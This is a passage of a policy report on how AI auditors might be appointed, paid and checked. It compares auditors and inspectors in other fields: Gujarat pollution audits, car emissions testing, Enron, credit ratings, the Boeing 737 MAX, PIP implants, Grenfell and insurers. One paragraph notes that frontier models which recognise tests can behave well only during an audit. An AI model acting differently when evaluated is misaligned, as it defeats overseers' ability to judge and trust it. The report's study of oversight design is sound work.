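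Every plant in the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Some separate evidence suggests that accuracy pay helped, because reported pollution in the treated group had been falling, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began. But accuracy pay started everywhere at the same time, so something else might have caused the rise. The higher fee probably did little on its own. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average payment rose by only 21,000.

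They also argue that the parts work only in combination. Without re-checks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant. Even with re-checks, auditors who aren't randomly assigned still want a reputation for leniency because it wins clients. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. A government that adopts only the central fund and still lets developers choose their auditors therefore can't cite Gujarat as evidence that its scheme will work.

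The researchers tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They warn that two years may be too short to reveal its weaknesses, because the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Vehicle emissions tests

Most US states that test car emissions use private garages. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* reports that 27 states license many private firms, 11 run their own testing stations, one does both, and one licenses a private monopoly.

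Many of these garages also repair cars, so a garage that fails a car may win the repair job. Even so, Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, used records of individual inspections in California and found that motorists can generally give firms and inspectors a reason to pass them. Hubbard later summarized the result as showing that inspection firms tend to help vehicles pass. An earlier version of the study, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found that motorists were 30 percent more likely to return to a firm that had passed them than to one that had failed them. It also found that an independent garage that failed one more car a month lost an average of 5.6 inspections a month over the long run. Service stations and new-car dealers lost fewer.

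The test fee is small, and the garage cares more about the rest of the customer's business. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) reports that New York State fixed the fee at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, while servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, about half of it gross profit for the garage. An AI auditor that also sells consulting to a developer is in a similar position, and a rule that fixes only the audit fee would not cover most of the money the developer pays it.

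Bennett and colleagues studied how competition affects inspectors, using 28 million tests at 11,423 New York stations from 2007 to 2010. With the price fixed, a station could attract motorists by being quick or pleasant, or by passing their cars. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate, after adjustment for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, that rise amounts to passing roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival made about three times as much difference as the average rival. The researchers estimate that nearby competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

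Places with many garages might simply have better cars, but several details fit leniency better:

- Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and electric utilities, have no customers to lose. Their pass rates didn't rise when there were other stations nearby.
- The rules made it easier to cheat on cars built before 2001, because the test could go ahead with two of the car's self-checks incomplete, against one for newer cars. Rivals raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones.
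- Stations in their first year responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones did. They had few regular customers, and 40 percent of them closed within the year. New stations with no rival nearby were slightly stricter than established ones.

Among stations with no rival nearby, those testing their own vehicles were also stricter, passing about 4 percentage points fewer vehicles than those open to the public, after the same adjustments. They were first-party checkers, which NTIA warned may be more forgiving than outsiders. Perhaps a utility is more willing than a motorist to learn that its vehicle is faulty. Fleet vehicles may also get harder use and so have more faults.

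Bennett and colleagues don't claim to have proved that competition causes leniency, because garages weren't randomly assigned to neighbourhoods. Licensing alone clearly didn't prevent leniency. The state checked its stations both openly and undercover, and in 2010 it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

A tougher standard doesn't solve the problem either if the inspectors' incentives stay the same. Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately, though few of their engines can have improved that quickly.

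### Factory audits

Clothing, toy and electronics brands pay auditing firms to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, blocked exits, unpaid wages and similar violations. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, all done by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009, at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Every factory had at least two audits, so the study could compare audits of the same factory by different teams and on different terms.

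Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. In nearly every case the brand had decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so these factories had less control over their audits than the Gujarat plants did. Even so, auditors seem to have been somewhat more lenient because the factory was paying. Interviewees said that brands didn't base the decision about payment on a factory's attitude or record, which makes it less likely that the factories that paid were simply better ones.

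The rest of the findings concern who was on the team. Auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors look where they looked last time and grow friendly with the managers. Their interviewees said that most workers in these factories were women, who talked more openly to female auditors. Among teams with nobody over 30, an extra year of experience with the company was initially associated with about 6 percent more reported violations, and the increase got smaller with each further year.

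All these auditors worked for the same firm, so the choice of firm determines only part of an audit's quality. A public body that appoints an AI auditor would benefit from looking at the people the firm plans to send and how many of them examined the same developer last time.

In this study, unlike Gujarat's, nobody re-inspected the factories, so a longer list of violations may come from a better search or a fussier auditor. Short and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only the kinds of violation that auditors interpret the same way everywhere. As an example of how wrong a clean result can be, they cite a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. Within weeks, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

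### Public inspectors

These studies provide a good deal of evidence about private inspectors and how to hire them, but they don't compare private inspectors with public ones doing the same job. Both groups of plants in Gujarat had private auditors, and Bennett and colleagues compared private stations with one another. When New Jersey considered replacing its state-run stations with private garages in 1980, critics feared weaker enforcement. The New York results make that fear reasonable, but they don't show how strict the state's own employees would have been.

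Gujarat's High Court ordered private audits in 1996 because it thought inspections by the state's pollution board, which is responsible for about 20,000 plants, were failing to enforce the standards. The board did little with the audits because it believed the reports were too inaccurate to use. Local industry later asked the court to abolish the audits on the ground that the board never followed them up.

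In the year before the experiment, though, the board inspected nearly four fifths of the plants in the sample, and about a tenth had their utilities cut off at least once. Nobody re-measured what the board's inspectors found, so the experiment doesn't show whether they were more honest than the private auditors or there were just too few of them.

Short and colleagues review research that found some of the same failings in government inspectors elsewhere, even where no fee was involved. Inspectors who keep returning to the same company start to give it the benefit of the doubt and impose milder penalties. Inspectors applying the same rules reach different results. New inspectors, who know too little about an industry to judge which violations are dangerous, tend to cite everything. An AI agency with inexperienced staff might do the same and write long reports in which a serious problem is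 hard to find.

Better pay would help an agency recruit, but pay alone may not keep staff honest. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when there was a reasonable chance of an audit. A public audit body therefore also needs someone to re-check its work, and few organisations could do that for a government AI institute. Another country's institute might be the most practical choice.

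### What carries over to frontier AI

In Gujarat, someone from an engineering college could measure the same chimney ten days later to check whether the auditor had told the truth. Most conclusions about a frontier model can't be checked this way. Auditors disagree about methods, there are few developers to audit, and the disasters that would expose a bad audit are rare.

There would be so few audits of frontier AI that a regulator would struggle to tell whether a reform had worked. Suppose it repeated the Gujarat comparison for AI and could somehow establish whether each audit had wrongly cleared the developer. If wrongful clearances fell from 29 to 5 percent of audits, as false readings did in Gujarat, the regulator would need about 40 audits under each system for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. With five developers each audited twice a year, collecting those 80 audits would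 take eight years. Detecting an effect as small as that of one extra New York garage would take more than a million audits under each system. A government will therefore have to choose its system largely on evidence from other industries.

The basic finding about incentives probably applies to AI auditors too, since they want repeat work from a client as much as garages do. Credit rating is a closer match to AI auditing than car testing is, because agencies make complicated judgements that may take years to prove wrong. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Bennett and colleagues cite evidence that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Neither result shows how lenient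 an AI auditor would be, and there is no reason to expect an 80 percent improvement from reform.

The New York findings suggest that licensing more auditors will do harm if developers choose among them. A larger pool looks much safer if someone else chooses. The findings also suggest that new firms need the most scrutiny, and most AI auditors are new.

Duflo and colleagues expect auditors in a concentrated market to have stronger incentives to protect their reputations, even when clients hire them. Writing a few years after the financial crisis, they add that recent American experience suggests these incentives aren't enough without oversight.

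Re-checks carry over to some parts of an AI audit. A second team can confirm that a developer keeps the access logs its policy requires, or rerun a fixed set of dangerous requests on the same version of the model and count the refusals. But two honest teams searching for hidden abilities may find different things. Paying auditors to agree with a second team, as Gujarat did, would encourage predictable tests and penalise an auditor who found something the other team missed. A regulator could still have the second team try to reproduce the reported findings and review the first team's records of what it tried. This would catch invented results and very thin searches, but might miss a careful search in the wrong place.

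Random assignment is also harder with only a handful of qualified auditors, because many of them will have worked for the developer in question or its competitors. An auditor also needs time to learn how a developer works, so changing firms every year would waste a lot of effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of effort, as in financial auditing. But in the factory study, returning auditors reported fewer violations, which favors changing auditors more often. One compromise would be to keep the same firm for several years and replace some of its people each time, but neither study tested this or specifies how long a term should be.

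The link between audits and penalties should also hold for frontier AI, because a developer that faces no penalty for an adverse finding has less reason to act on it, even if the auditor is honest.

Changing how auditors are appointed and paid also does little about a subject that behaves well only during the test. The Gujarat plants knew their audit dates in advance, and Duflo and colleagues note that they could have switched on their pollution controls for the day. An honest auditor would then have reported a clean reading. Frontier models that recognise tests can produce the same result without any decision by the developer, and an auditor appointed and paid by a public body would be no better placed to notice than one hired by the developer.

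## Delegated and state-run oversight in four industries

Accounting, aviation, medical devices and building control have used both private and public inspectors, and official investigators have examined failures in each industry. The investigators could demand internal records that researchers rarely see, so these cases help show how each arrangement fails. They are a poor guide to how often it fails, because inquiries follow disasters.

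### Company accounts

Before 2002, American accountants largely supervised themselves. Their professional body wrote the auditing standards, and the big firms reviewed one another's work. Enron, an energy trading company, chose Arthur Andersen as its auditor and in 2000 paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts in separate partnerships, some run by Enron's finance chief. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A month later, Andersen announced that Deloitte, a competitor, had reviewed its audit practice and given it a clean report.

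A US Senate subcommittee put most of the blage on Enron's directors, faulting them, among other things, for letting Andersen do consulting and internal audit work while also serving as the outside auditor. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. The act requires a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor, though the company still pays for the audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

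The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others every three years. It also inspects firms abroad, and its *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget* mentions firms in China and Hong Kong. Poor audits were still common two decades after Enron. Of the audits PCAOB staff examined in 2023, about 46 percent had at least one serious deficiency, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In 2024 the figure was about 39 percent overall and about 20 percent at the four largest US firms. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because inspectors pick many audits that look risky, and an auditor with too little evidence may still have reached the right conclusion.

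A levy pays for most of the budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Listed companies owe $280.3 million for 2026 and brokers and dealers $25.7 million, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*. No company can withhold its share because it dislikes an inspection. However, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget. The PCAOB (2025) asked for $362.1 million for 2026, 9.4 percent less than the year before. The SEC approved that amount in January and cut the levy by 18.4 percent, as CFO Dive reported. The chair's pay fell by 52 percent and the other members' by 42 percent. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, called this "an initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission".

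Automatic federal spending cuts also apply to the PCAOB and required a 5.7 percent reduction for 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB’s 2026 budget with major cuts to spending*. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and transfer its duties to the SEC, but the provision didn't survive in the Senate. A levy on AI developers would similarly take away their control over an auditor's income, but whoever sets the levy could then pressure the auditor.

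The PCAOB doesn't inspect audits of most private companies, including FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 owing its customers billions of dollars. *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, an opinion piece by the AI policy researcher Scholl, reports that FTX's accountants paid a fine of $745,000. In the earlier invented example, an honest auditor could expect to lose $3 million by reporting an adverse finding. A $745,000 fine would not outweigh that loss even if an auditor who hid the finding were certain to be caught, although lost business might.

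Andersen's collapse was a far heavier penalty, but Scholl points out that governments have since avoided destroying another large accounting firm, because so few remain. In 2005, for example, prosecutors settled a tax-shelter case against KPMG for $456 million instead of taking the firm to trial. A regulator with only three or four competent AI auditors would have the same reason to hesitate before revoking one's licence.

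### Credit ratings

Rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before 2008, the SEC officially recognised a few of them and many financial rules relied on their grades, but the agencies set their own rating methods. A bank that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agency that rated them, so it could shop for top grades. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the AI auditor's position.

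The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's had given its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. It concluded that the crisis could not have happened without the credit rating agencies. It also found that Moody's had used outdated models and hadn't properly checked the mortgages behind the securities. Leniency for the sake of fees was therefore only part of the problem, and an agency with no reason to please the banks could have made some of the same mistakes.

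Congress gave the SEC powers to register and inspect rating agencies in 2006 and strengthened them in 2010. The Senate also voted to create a board that would assign an agency to each new security of this kind, but the final law left that decision to the SEC, which never set one up. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities. Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government claims over its ratings, and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017. Scholl argues that such penalties came too late and were never large enough to threaten the agencies' survival, whereas a strict agency would have lost business at once. Critics of licensed AI auditors often cite this history because the rating agencies also had government recognition.

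### Aircraft certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for US aircraft and decides whether a new design meets them. For more than fifty years it has let manufacturers' employees do part of the checking, because they know the aircraft best and its own staff is limited. Under a programme set up in 2005, the FAA gives this authority to the company and has less say over which employees use it. At Boeing these employees, called authorised representatives, were on the company's payroll and checked its designs on the government's behalf.

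The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used readings from only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight less than five months later. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

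The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of how the aircraft was certified. The FAA had meant to delegate low-risk, well-understood designs and to examine for itself anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. The committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and that this had made its oversight less effective.

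In a Boeing survey that same month, 39 percent of the authorised representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". Some representatives noticed important problems with the MAX and raised them inside Boeing, but they didn't tell the FAA because no rule required them to. Their deep access to the company was therefore of little use to the regulator. If a law let an AI developer's own safety staff certify its models, it would need to require them to report their concerns directly to the regulator. Outside evaluators who work inside a developer would need the same obligation.

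Some of the FAA's own senior managers overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favour, in disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's aircraft certification staff, 56 percent thought outside influence on the agency was excessive and affecting safety. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure calls this regulatory capture.

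The FAA was also short of people to supervise the work it had delegated. The transport department's inspector general found in 2015 that the agency had no thorough method for deciding how many supervisory staff it needed, and that the agency's own findings often concerned paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the MAX was certified, three unions objected to a plan that they said would cut engineers' role in overseeing certification by 60 percent and rely more on later audits. They warned that an audit months or years afterwards might not find an unsafe design until many aircraft were carrying passengers.

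The FAA's penalties gave Boeing little reason to change. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of enforcement cases over manufacturing and other faults, with up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. Its gross profits from 2010 to 2015 exceeded $80 billion. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations under the settlement and that the FAA had imposed none of the extra penalties.

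Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX had complied with the regulations. If they were right, even a fully independent inspector who checked only for compliance might have passed it. Similarly, an AI auditor who checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework could pass a developer whose framework overlooks a danger.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and they examined only Boeing's use of the programme. Delegation has a better record than the MAX suggests. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had a single passenger death, even though manufacturers did most of the certification work. In 2018, four manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The committee argues that the good record made Boeing and the FAA complacent. Delegation may work reasonably well for familiar parts, whose failures engineers have studied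 for decades, and badly for new systems like MCAS. Much of what an AI auditor examines is also new, so Boeing's arrangement is a poor model for the technical tests.

The FAA took back some of the work in 2019, when it stopped letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificate that each newly built MAX needs before delivery. It later did the same for the 787. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve individual representatives again and give them advisers inside the agency, and it sets penalties for managers who interfere with the representatives. The FAA did not end delegation, and in September 2025 it allowed Boeing to issue some airworthiness certificates again, with the company and the agency alternating weeks.

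### Medical devices

In the EU, the manufacturer of a higher-risk medical device needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a national government has designated. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, used the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which reviewed PIP's documents and visited its factory by appointment. PIP was filling most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, and its staff hid the evidence before each visit. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of an unusual number of ruptures. By then, about 300,000 women had received PIP implants.

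A surprise visit or a laboratory test of one implant might have exposed PIP years earlier. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law at the time did not require notified bodies to do either unless they had evidence that a device might not comply. French appeal judges still found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

EU medical device rules that took effect in 2021 require notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. Experts from the Commission and several member states now examine a notified body before its own government can designate it. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body. Too few notified bodies qualified in time, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many older devices to 2027 or 2028. A government that sets strict requirements for AI auditors should expect a similar shortage at first, and decide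 in advance what developers must do in the meantime.

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does most reviews itself, funded partly by fees from manufacturers. It inspected PIP's factory in 2000, when the company wanted to sell saline-filled implants in America, and sent PIP a warning letter about its manufacturing. That is some evidence for public inspection, although the visit didn't concern the silicone gel. The FDA has also let bad devices through. In 2005 it cleared a metal hip joint made by DePuy without asking for a clinical trial, because the joint resembled products already on sale. DePuy recalled it in 2010 after many patients needed a second operation.

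Since the late 1990s, the FDA has also let manufacturers of some low- and moderate-risk medical devices hire an accredited private reviewer, who makes a recommendation to the agency. The FDA makes the final decision, so it can overrule a reviewer who is too lenient, provided that it keeps enough experts to notice.

### Building control in England

Ministers set England's building regulations, and a building control body checks each project against them. The Building Act 1984 opened this work to private firms, then called approved inspectors, to make it more efficient and give builders a choice. For most projects, the developer or owner still chooses and pays either the local council or a private firm. Only councils have enforcement powers, so a private firm that wants formal action has to hand the project over to the council. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the engineer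 Judith Hackitt chaired, counted nearly 250 council services and about 80 private firms.

In June 2017 a fire killed 72 people in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London that a recent refurbishment had covered in combustible panels. The tower belonged to the borough of Kensington and Chelsea, whose own building control department had inspected the refurbishment. The public inquiry's final report of September 2024 found that the department had not properly examined the design or the materials, and had failed to ensure that the finished building complied with building regulations.

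The inquiry traced part of the wider problem to competition. Private inspectors and the councils competing with them both wanted to win and keep clients, and many builders and architects came to see building control mainly as a source of advice. A council department that was too strict could lose the fees from a builder's next project, just as a New York garage could lose a motorist's business, so public operation doesn't guarantee freedom from client pressure.

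The National House Building Council (NHBC) was the only private inspector until the late 1990s. The inquiry found that, despite being a nonprofit, the NHBC had been unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely they used combustible insulation on tall buildings.

Kensington and Chelsea had a second conflict of interest, because one part of the council was checking another part's project. Ending competition would not have removed this conflict. The panel warns that a large authority can ignore its own building control department if the department is weak. A government could face a similar problem if it audits an AI developer that it invests in or whose models it relies on.

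Private and council inspectors also have different weaknesses. The Building Control Independent Panel heard that some private firms delayed calling for enforcement to protect client relationships, and that competition could push fees below the cost of a proper check. When a firm closes, as those in the Assent Group did, its unfinished projects go back to the councils. Councils have the legal powers to enforce, but often lack the staff and lawyers to use them and are reluctant to take the risk. Many can't match private salaries, and some put building control fees into their general budgets.

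Changes to the rules in 2012 and 2013 made things worse by removing several stages at which builders had to notify the council so it could inspect. The panel heard of standard houses and extensions that nobody inspected until completion, which left structural defects undetected. An AI auditor who sees only the finished model similarly has difficulty checking decisions the developer made during training.

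After the fire, the Building Safety Act 2022 put higher-risk buildings, mainly tall blocks of flats, under a new national regulator and ended the owner's choice of inspector for them. It also required individual inspectors to register. The panel would eventually end the choice of inspector for all other buildings too. It proposes fewer, larger public bodies, independent of the councils, that would assign each project according to its risk and the inspector's competence and capacity. Private firms would still carry out inspections, as would councils that wanted to, and the public body would issue the completion certificate. The panel also wants the new bodies to pay market salaries and their fee income to be reserved for building control. During the transition, clients could state a preference but not make the final choice.

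The Building Control Independent Panel would let private inspectors order work to stop. It also asks the government to consider a minimum set of inspections for common types of building, so that inspection firms can't compete by making fewer visits. The UK Government's *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026) accepts the panel's diagnosis but commits only to further analysis and, where required, consultation.

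The panel gathered its evidence from written submissions, meetings and regional visits. Nobody re-inspected a sample of buildings in the way that engineering colleges re-measured chimneys in Gujarat, so the size of the effect is unknown. Scotland might offer a comparison, because private firms don't compete with its councils for this work. The Scottish Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations* (2026) concludes that the issues the panel considered don't relate to Scotland. That is fair about competition for fees, but it doesn't show that Scottish inspectors find more defects.

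### A regulator with no clients to lose

The English councils depended partly on fees from the people they inspected, but the SEC staff who examined Bernard Madoff did not. For many years Madoff, a New York investment manager, claimed to trade shares while paying withdrawals with other clients' money. When he was arrested in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed. SEC staff had repeatedly received credible and specific allegations since at least 1999, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Program Improvements Needed Within the SEC’s Division of Enforcement* (2009), but never recommended that the commission act on them.

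Corruption doesn't seem to explain why the SEC missed Madoff's fraud. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that any financial or other improper connection with Madoff had influenced the staff's work. It also found that a relationship between an SEC official and Madoff's niece hadn't affected the examinations. The SEC had received "more than ample information" in detailed complaints, according to the inspector general's summary, which appears in beSpacific's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009).

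The inspector general mainly blamed incompetence. SEC staff conducted three examinations and two investigations without confirming Madoff's trades with an independent third party. Many were inexperienced, and they tended to accept his answers. The SEC had the legal power to demand the records that would have exposed him, but its staff didn't use it well. Harry Markopolos, an analyst at another investment firm, had worked out that the returns were implausible and had told the SEC so several times. A public AI auditor would need a way to receive such warnings and a duty to record why it dismissed any of them.

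Private oversight also failed in the Madoff case. His auditor was a tiny accounting practice, and the PCAOB had no programme for inspecting the auditors of private brokerages like his. Congress gave it that job in 2010, which is why brokers and dealers now pay part of the levy.

### Four ways to fail

An overseer can fail because it gains from leniency, because its staff can't recognise a problem, because it can't see the relevant evidence, or because nothing happens after an adverse finding. A remedy for one failure may do nothing for the others. Assigning rating agencies at random would have given them less reason to please banks, but a similar reform at the SEC would not have helped staff who didn't know to check Madoff's trades. PIP could have hidden its silicone from a publicly appointed auditor too, if that auditor had also announced its visits. The table groups the cases by these four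 failures.

| Operator and case | Motive | Competence | Access | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditor: Andersen at Enron | Client paid large fees for audit and other work | A competitor's review gave it a clean report | Not the main problem | Clients left only after investors had lost their money |
| Private rating agencies: mortgage securities | Banks could go to a competitor | Outdated models | Agencies did too little to check the mortgages | Large settlements came years after the crash |
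| Company staff acting for the state: Boeing | 39% reported undue pressure | Some spotted important problems | Good, but they had no duty to tell the FAA | Depended on the FAA |
| Government agency: FAA and the 737 MAX | Managers overruled experts in Boeing's favour | Weak planning of oversight staff | Boeing's representatives passed on too little | Small penalties, not fully used |
| Private notified body: TÜV Rheinland at PIP | Manufacturer chose and paid it | French judges found negligence | Announced visits, no tests of implants | It found nothing to act on |
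| Private inspectors: English buildings | Wanted to keep clients | Uneven | Sometimes no visit until completion | Had to hand the project to the council |
| Councils: English buildings | Competed for fees, and sometimes checked their own projects | Low pay and too few specialists | Fewer required notifications after 2012–13 | Had powers but seldom used them |
| Government agency: SEC and Madoff | No improper influence found | Inexperienced staff never verified the trades | Strong legal powers, poorly used | Staff never recommended action |

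## Insurers as inspectors, under public and private management

Andersen, Moody's and TÜV Rheinland sold opinions, and other people bore most of the loss when those opinions were wrong. An insurer must pay part of the loss itself, so it has its own reason to look for faults. Some advocates of AI audits therefore hope that insurers will demand them. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, expects insurers to make independent evaluations a condition of cover, saying that "insurance moves fast", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. One of AVERI's funders, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells cover of this kind.

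### How an insurer becomes an inspector

Steam boilers are the classic example of insurers acting as inspectors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes an 1865 boiler explosion at a German brewery that killed one person and injured several. A qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections weren't yet common. More than 20 businessmen then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the first TÜV. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866 and sold inspection and insurance together.

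A boiler insurer could influence an owner by charging more for an old boiler, or by sending an engineer to inspect it before agreeing to cover it. It could also require the owner to replace a worn safety valve, and cancel the policy if the owner didn't. Many US states still accept a report from an insurer's licensed inspector in place of a visit from a state inspector.

The insurer inspects when an inspection costs less than the claims it prevents. Suppose an explosion would cost the insurer $100,000 and an uninspected boiler has a 2 percent chance of exploding in a year (these figures are invented). The expected annual claim is $2,000. If a $300 inspection reduces the chance to 0.5 percent, the expected claim falls to $500, and the insurer can cut its premium and still earn more.

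Like any inspector, an insurer can lose a client by being strict. In the earlier invented example, an honest auditor could expect to lose $3 million in future business, and leniency was profitable because nobody was likely to find out. An insurer has to pay the claim whether or not anyone discovers its leniency. For an insurer with $50 million of cover, overlooking a fault has an expected cost above $3 million if the fault raises the chance of a full claim by more than 6 percentage points. With $2 billion of cover, the threshold falls to 0.15 points. An insurer with a small policy at stake may therefore inspect no better than an ordinary auditor.

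Having an insurer doesn't guarantee a good inspection either. The breast implant maker PIP had liability insurance from Allianz and a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, and neither company discovered that PIP was using industrial silicone.

### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Economists usually expect insurance to make people less careful, because somebody else will pay for an accident. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* that insurers can more than offset this effect, known as moral hazard, and sometimes regulate conduct better than government does. Regulators earn the same whatever the results, and they often inspect only a small sample of what they regulate. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower the premium and win customers from its competitors.

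Insurers can also save money on checking what clients tell them by accepting most application forms as they stand and closely investigating only the clients who later make a claim. If a client lied about something important, the insurer can refuse to pay, and this threat encourages honest answers. The approach would work less well for AI disasters, because refusing to pay would mostly hurt the victims.

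Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who are also law professors, replied in 2022 that this is too much to expect of insurers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets out some of their objections. An insurer that pays to make a client safer may lose that client to a competitor, which can offer a lower premium because it didn't pay for the safety work. A deductible, the part of each loss that the client pays, encourages care only because the insurance doesn't cover it.

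The two sides agree that insurers try to limit moral hazard, but disagree about how often insurers do more than that. An inspection that only restores the care the policy discouraged doesn't make the public safer, because insurance reduces harm only if an insured company takes more care than it would if it had no insurance and faced the whole loss itself.

Trout, who works for AIUC, finds that whether insurance reduces harm depends on the risk and the insurer. Insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made it worse. Even sceptics accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses. Most success stories involve mutuals, insurers owned by their customers.

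Cyber insurance is a closer precedent for AI, but a less encouraging one. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that cyber insurers did little to make their clients more secure. Because brokers and clients resisted anything more intrusive, insurers relied on long questionnaires, which often missed how a company had set up its safeguards. Most premiums depended on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. After an attack, the lawyers whom insurers supplied sometimes didn't want a record of which safeguards had been in place, in case it came up in court. Insurers therefore struggled to learn which safeguards worked.

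Trout replies that cyber insurers have generally priced the risk well. In 2017, the year of the large WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, claims came to only about 32 percent of premiums. Both accounts can be right, because an insurer can charge an industry enough in total without knowing which clients are careful. Its profits are therefore poor evidence that it would make a good auditor.

### Public and private insurers compared

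Insurance involves three jobs that different organisations can do: bearing the loss, setting the price, and inspecting clients and administering their policies. American workers' compensation, flood insurance and nuclear insurance divide them differently.

Workers' compensation pays employees for injuries at work, whoever was at fault. In Ohio, Washington, North Dakota and Wyoming, employers buy it from a state fund with no private competitors, though some large employers in Ohio and Washington can insure themselves. In California, New York and some other states, a state fund competes with private insurers. In the remaining states, only private companies sell it.

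Private insurers have in recent years spent roughly a quarter of their workers' compensation premiums on commissions, taxes and overheads, before the cost of handling claims. A fund with no competitors has no brokers to pay and no shareholders, so it ought to spend less. But expense ratios are hard to compare:

- A fund with $200 million in running costs and $2 billion in premiums has an expense ratio of 10 percent. If its investments do well and it halves its premiums, the ratio rises to 20 percent, although it has wasted nothing.
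- A fund that must accept employers whom private insurers refuse will have more difficult clients.
- Safety inspections are a cost, so an insurer that does more of them can look less efficient.

Public and private insurers both do safety work. Ohio's fund gives employers grants for safer equipment. In Washington, the department that runs the fund also enforces workplace safety law, so it can use claims records to decide where to send inspectors. Private insurers advise employers on training and workplace layout. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers tied each employer's premium to its own past claims, especially at larger firms. State funds do this too, so the benefit doesn't require private ownership. But this way of setting premiums depends on a record of claims, which a frontier AI developer may not have until after a disaster.

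Public ownership didn't keep Ohio's prices fair. Employers accused the fund of giving group-plan members excessive discounts and overcharging everyone else, and in 2014 it agreed to pay $420 million to settle the case.

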